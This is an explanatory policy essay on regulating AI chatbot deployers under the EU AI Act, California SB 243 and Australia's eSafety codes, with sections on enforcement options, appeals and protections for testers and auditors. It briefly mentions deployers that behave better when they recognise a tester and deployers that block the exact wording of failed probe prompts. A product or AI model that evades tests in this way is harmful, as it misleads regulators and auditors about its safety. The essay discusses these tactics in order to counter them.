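Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, they normally have up to 15 days to report after they or the deployer learns of one. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

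The provider has to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company that discovers a dangerous prompt should save the full prompt, the filter settings and the model version before fixing it, because the repair could destroy the best evidence.

The duty to report incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only after an incident has occurred, although the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the duty covers only high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. An ordinary companion app that encourages a child to fast might fall under neither duty.

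### What European authorities can inspect

National authorities supervise most deployers' products. The AI Office supervises a system only if the same company or group made both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Even then, there are exceptions for some sectors. For example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority normally supervises a diet coach that another company builds on OpenAI's model. The Council of the EU (2026) confirms that deployers outside the provider's own group also stay under national supervision.

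This division could make it harder to notice a fault that affects hundreds of products built on one model, because each authority might see only a few of them. The European Commission's *Article 75* partly addresses this by letting a national authority ask the AI Office for help when it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

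For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks were not enough. A 2019 EU product-safety regulation also lets them demand technical information about products in general, which probably covers system prompts.

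The same regulation lets authorities obtain and test products under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. The cover identity is useful against a deployer that behaves better when it recognises a tester.

In its own cases, the AI Office can order a company to open its system for examination and to preserve relevant data.

### What California and Australia ask for

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to operators that make companion chatbots available in the state, whoever built the underlying model. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in crisis to help, and they must publish its details. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

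From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number has the same weakness as a block rate, because a companion app with no referrals may have had no users in crisis or may have failed to recognise the ones it had. The annual report doesn't have to include filter settings or system prompts, but anyone injured by a violation can sue, and a court case could bring out more evidence than the report.

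Australia gives a regulator more of the initiative. In September 2025, the eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes that have covered companion chatbots since March 2026. Companies must assess the risk that their chatbots will expose children to material such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, and take measures such as age checks where the risk warrants them. Breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

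The Commissioner can also demand specific answers. In October 2025, the Commissioner sent legal notices to four companies that offer companion chatbots, asking how they protected children. Such notices could produce better evidence than California's annual count, because the Commissioner can ask about a particular safeguard and follow up on a vague answer. The evidence still depends on what the company chooses to reveal, so the Commissioner would need tests to check it.

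Both regimes determine coverage by what a product does for its users. That suits companion apps, but it would probably miss a diet coach that doesn't form a relationship with its users. The EU's transparency rules cover more products but require less information about what those products will do.

### Matching the response to the danger

A provider or platform has options besides a warning or a ban. Suppose a product has 10,000 conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000. The provider gives the deployer seven days to fix the problem. If nobody intervened during that week, the product would have 70 dangerous conversations and 69,930 safe ones.

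| Response during the week | Dangerous conversations that continue | Safe conversations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 70 | 0 |
| Forced minimum that blocks 80% of dangerous and 2% of safe conversations | 14 | About 1,400 |
| Throttling to a tenth of normal use | 7 | About 63,000 |
| Suspension | 0 | About 70,000 |

In this example, throttling blocks only seven more dangerous conversations than the forced minimum does, but it also blocks about 61,600 more safe ones. Throttling makes more sense when the danger comes from volume, as with an agent that sends thousands of fraudulent messages. If a tool is faulty, the provider could disable it and leave the rest of the product running.

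A notice is enough for a minor fault, or for a weak setting that hasn't produced harmful answers. A confirmed case of a toy helping a child to self-harm justifies immediate suspension. Suspending a crisis line could put people in danger, so the provider should first try a stricter filter on its answers and make sure users can reach a person.

Automatic suspension would punish many safe deployers, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when dangerous products are rare. Someone should confirm the audit result before a deployer is suspended, unless the possible harm is too serious to allow a delay.

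Deployers also need a way to appeal. They should receive the rule, the date, and the prompts and answers that failed, and a different reviewer should hear the appeal. The provider should keep some probe prompts secret for the retest, because a deployer could otherwise block the exact wording of the failed prompts without fixing the problem.

The AI Office's procedure contains several of these safeguards. The office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding. It can accept commitments from the company and make them binding, then reopen the case if the company breaks them. If the company ignores a correction order, the office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fines. A deployer whose provider cuts it off under a contract may have far fewer rights.

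Strict enforcement can also drive deployers to self-hosted models. Suppose a provider orders 50 dangerous deployers to change their settings, and 40 comply while 10 switch to self-hosted models. The provider's count of dangerous deployments falls from 50 to zero, but 10 of the products are still dangerous and now harder to inspect. A transparency report should therefore count departures separately from repairs. Nobody appears to have measured how often strict enforcement causes deployers to leave.

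In the EU, moving to an open-weight model doesn't end a system provider's legal duties. Open-source systems remain subject to the transparency rules, the prohibitions and, if they qualify, the high-risk rules. The regulator still has to find the product, which may be difficult if its maker doesn't disclose the underlying model.

### Should providers police their deployers?

One argument for making model providers responsible is that they can see patterns across thousands of customers and fix a shared fault once. Most of the custom GPTs that failed Rodriguez and colleagues' tests shared the failure with the plain model, so contacting their builders one by one would have been inefficient. Providers also profit from deployers and can cut off their access. A small toy maker may not know how to test for dangerous answers.

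Opponents reply that providers often can't tell what a product is for, and the same loose filter may be essential for a crisis line but reckless in a toy. Closer policing could also require providers to read more private conversations, which customers with zero data retention have often paid or negotiated to avoid. A provider that competes with its deployers could enforce its rules more strictly against them than against its own product. Deployers may also take less care if they expect the provider to catch their mistakes.

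These objections apply most strongly to a duty to monitor every conversation, and much less to a duty to act on credible reports. OpenAI didn't need to read other customers' conversations to respond to PIRG, and it could have required FoloToy to pass a retest before regaining access. Platforms could also check stored filter settings against a minimum with little effort and without reading any conversations. Responsibility for the system prompt and the product's purpose fits better with the deployer, who chooses both.

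A provider could ask deployers of children's and health products to state their purpose, users and safeguards when they open an account. False statements would still get through, but they would give the provider a clear reason to suspend the account once a test exposed them.

### Protecting testers and paying auditors

PIRG could test a toy that anyone could buy, but researchers who test online products may have to break the terms of service, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they automated their questions to the GPT Store. Such researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued, and a deployer could use either threat to suppress embarrassing results.

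A provider could promise in writing not to ban or sue testers who report problems privately first, avoid real customers' data and take no irreversible actions. The promise wouldn't bind the deployer or the hosting platform, so each would need to make its own. Criminals might pose as testers, which is a good reason to require testers to register for the riskiest work. If the provider alone decided who could register, it could exclude its critics, so it would be better for a regulator or an independent body to decide.

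Some tests also need protection from criminal law. According to the Council's text, the new EU ban on child sexual abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate compliance testing where national law provides a defence, so testers have to check the law in each country. The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to the authorities, but this isn't a general right to test.

Paid auditors have better access, but a deployer can choose a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor examines and hire someone else after a bad result. X changed auditors after a bad result in its first audit under the Digital Services Act. Publishing the scope of each audit would at least make narrow audits easier to notice.

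The company being audited can still pay for the audit if someone else chooses the auditor. The AI Act uses this arrangement for some high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission assigns the assessment to an approved testing body and can withdraw the work if the body performs poorly, while the company that provides the system pays the fees. The body then has less reason to please the company, although it has a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission.
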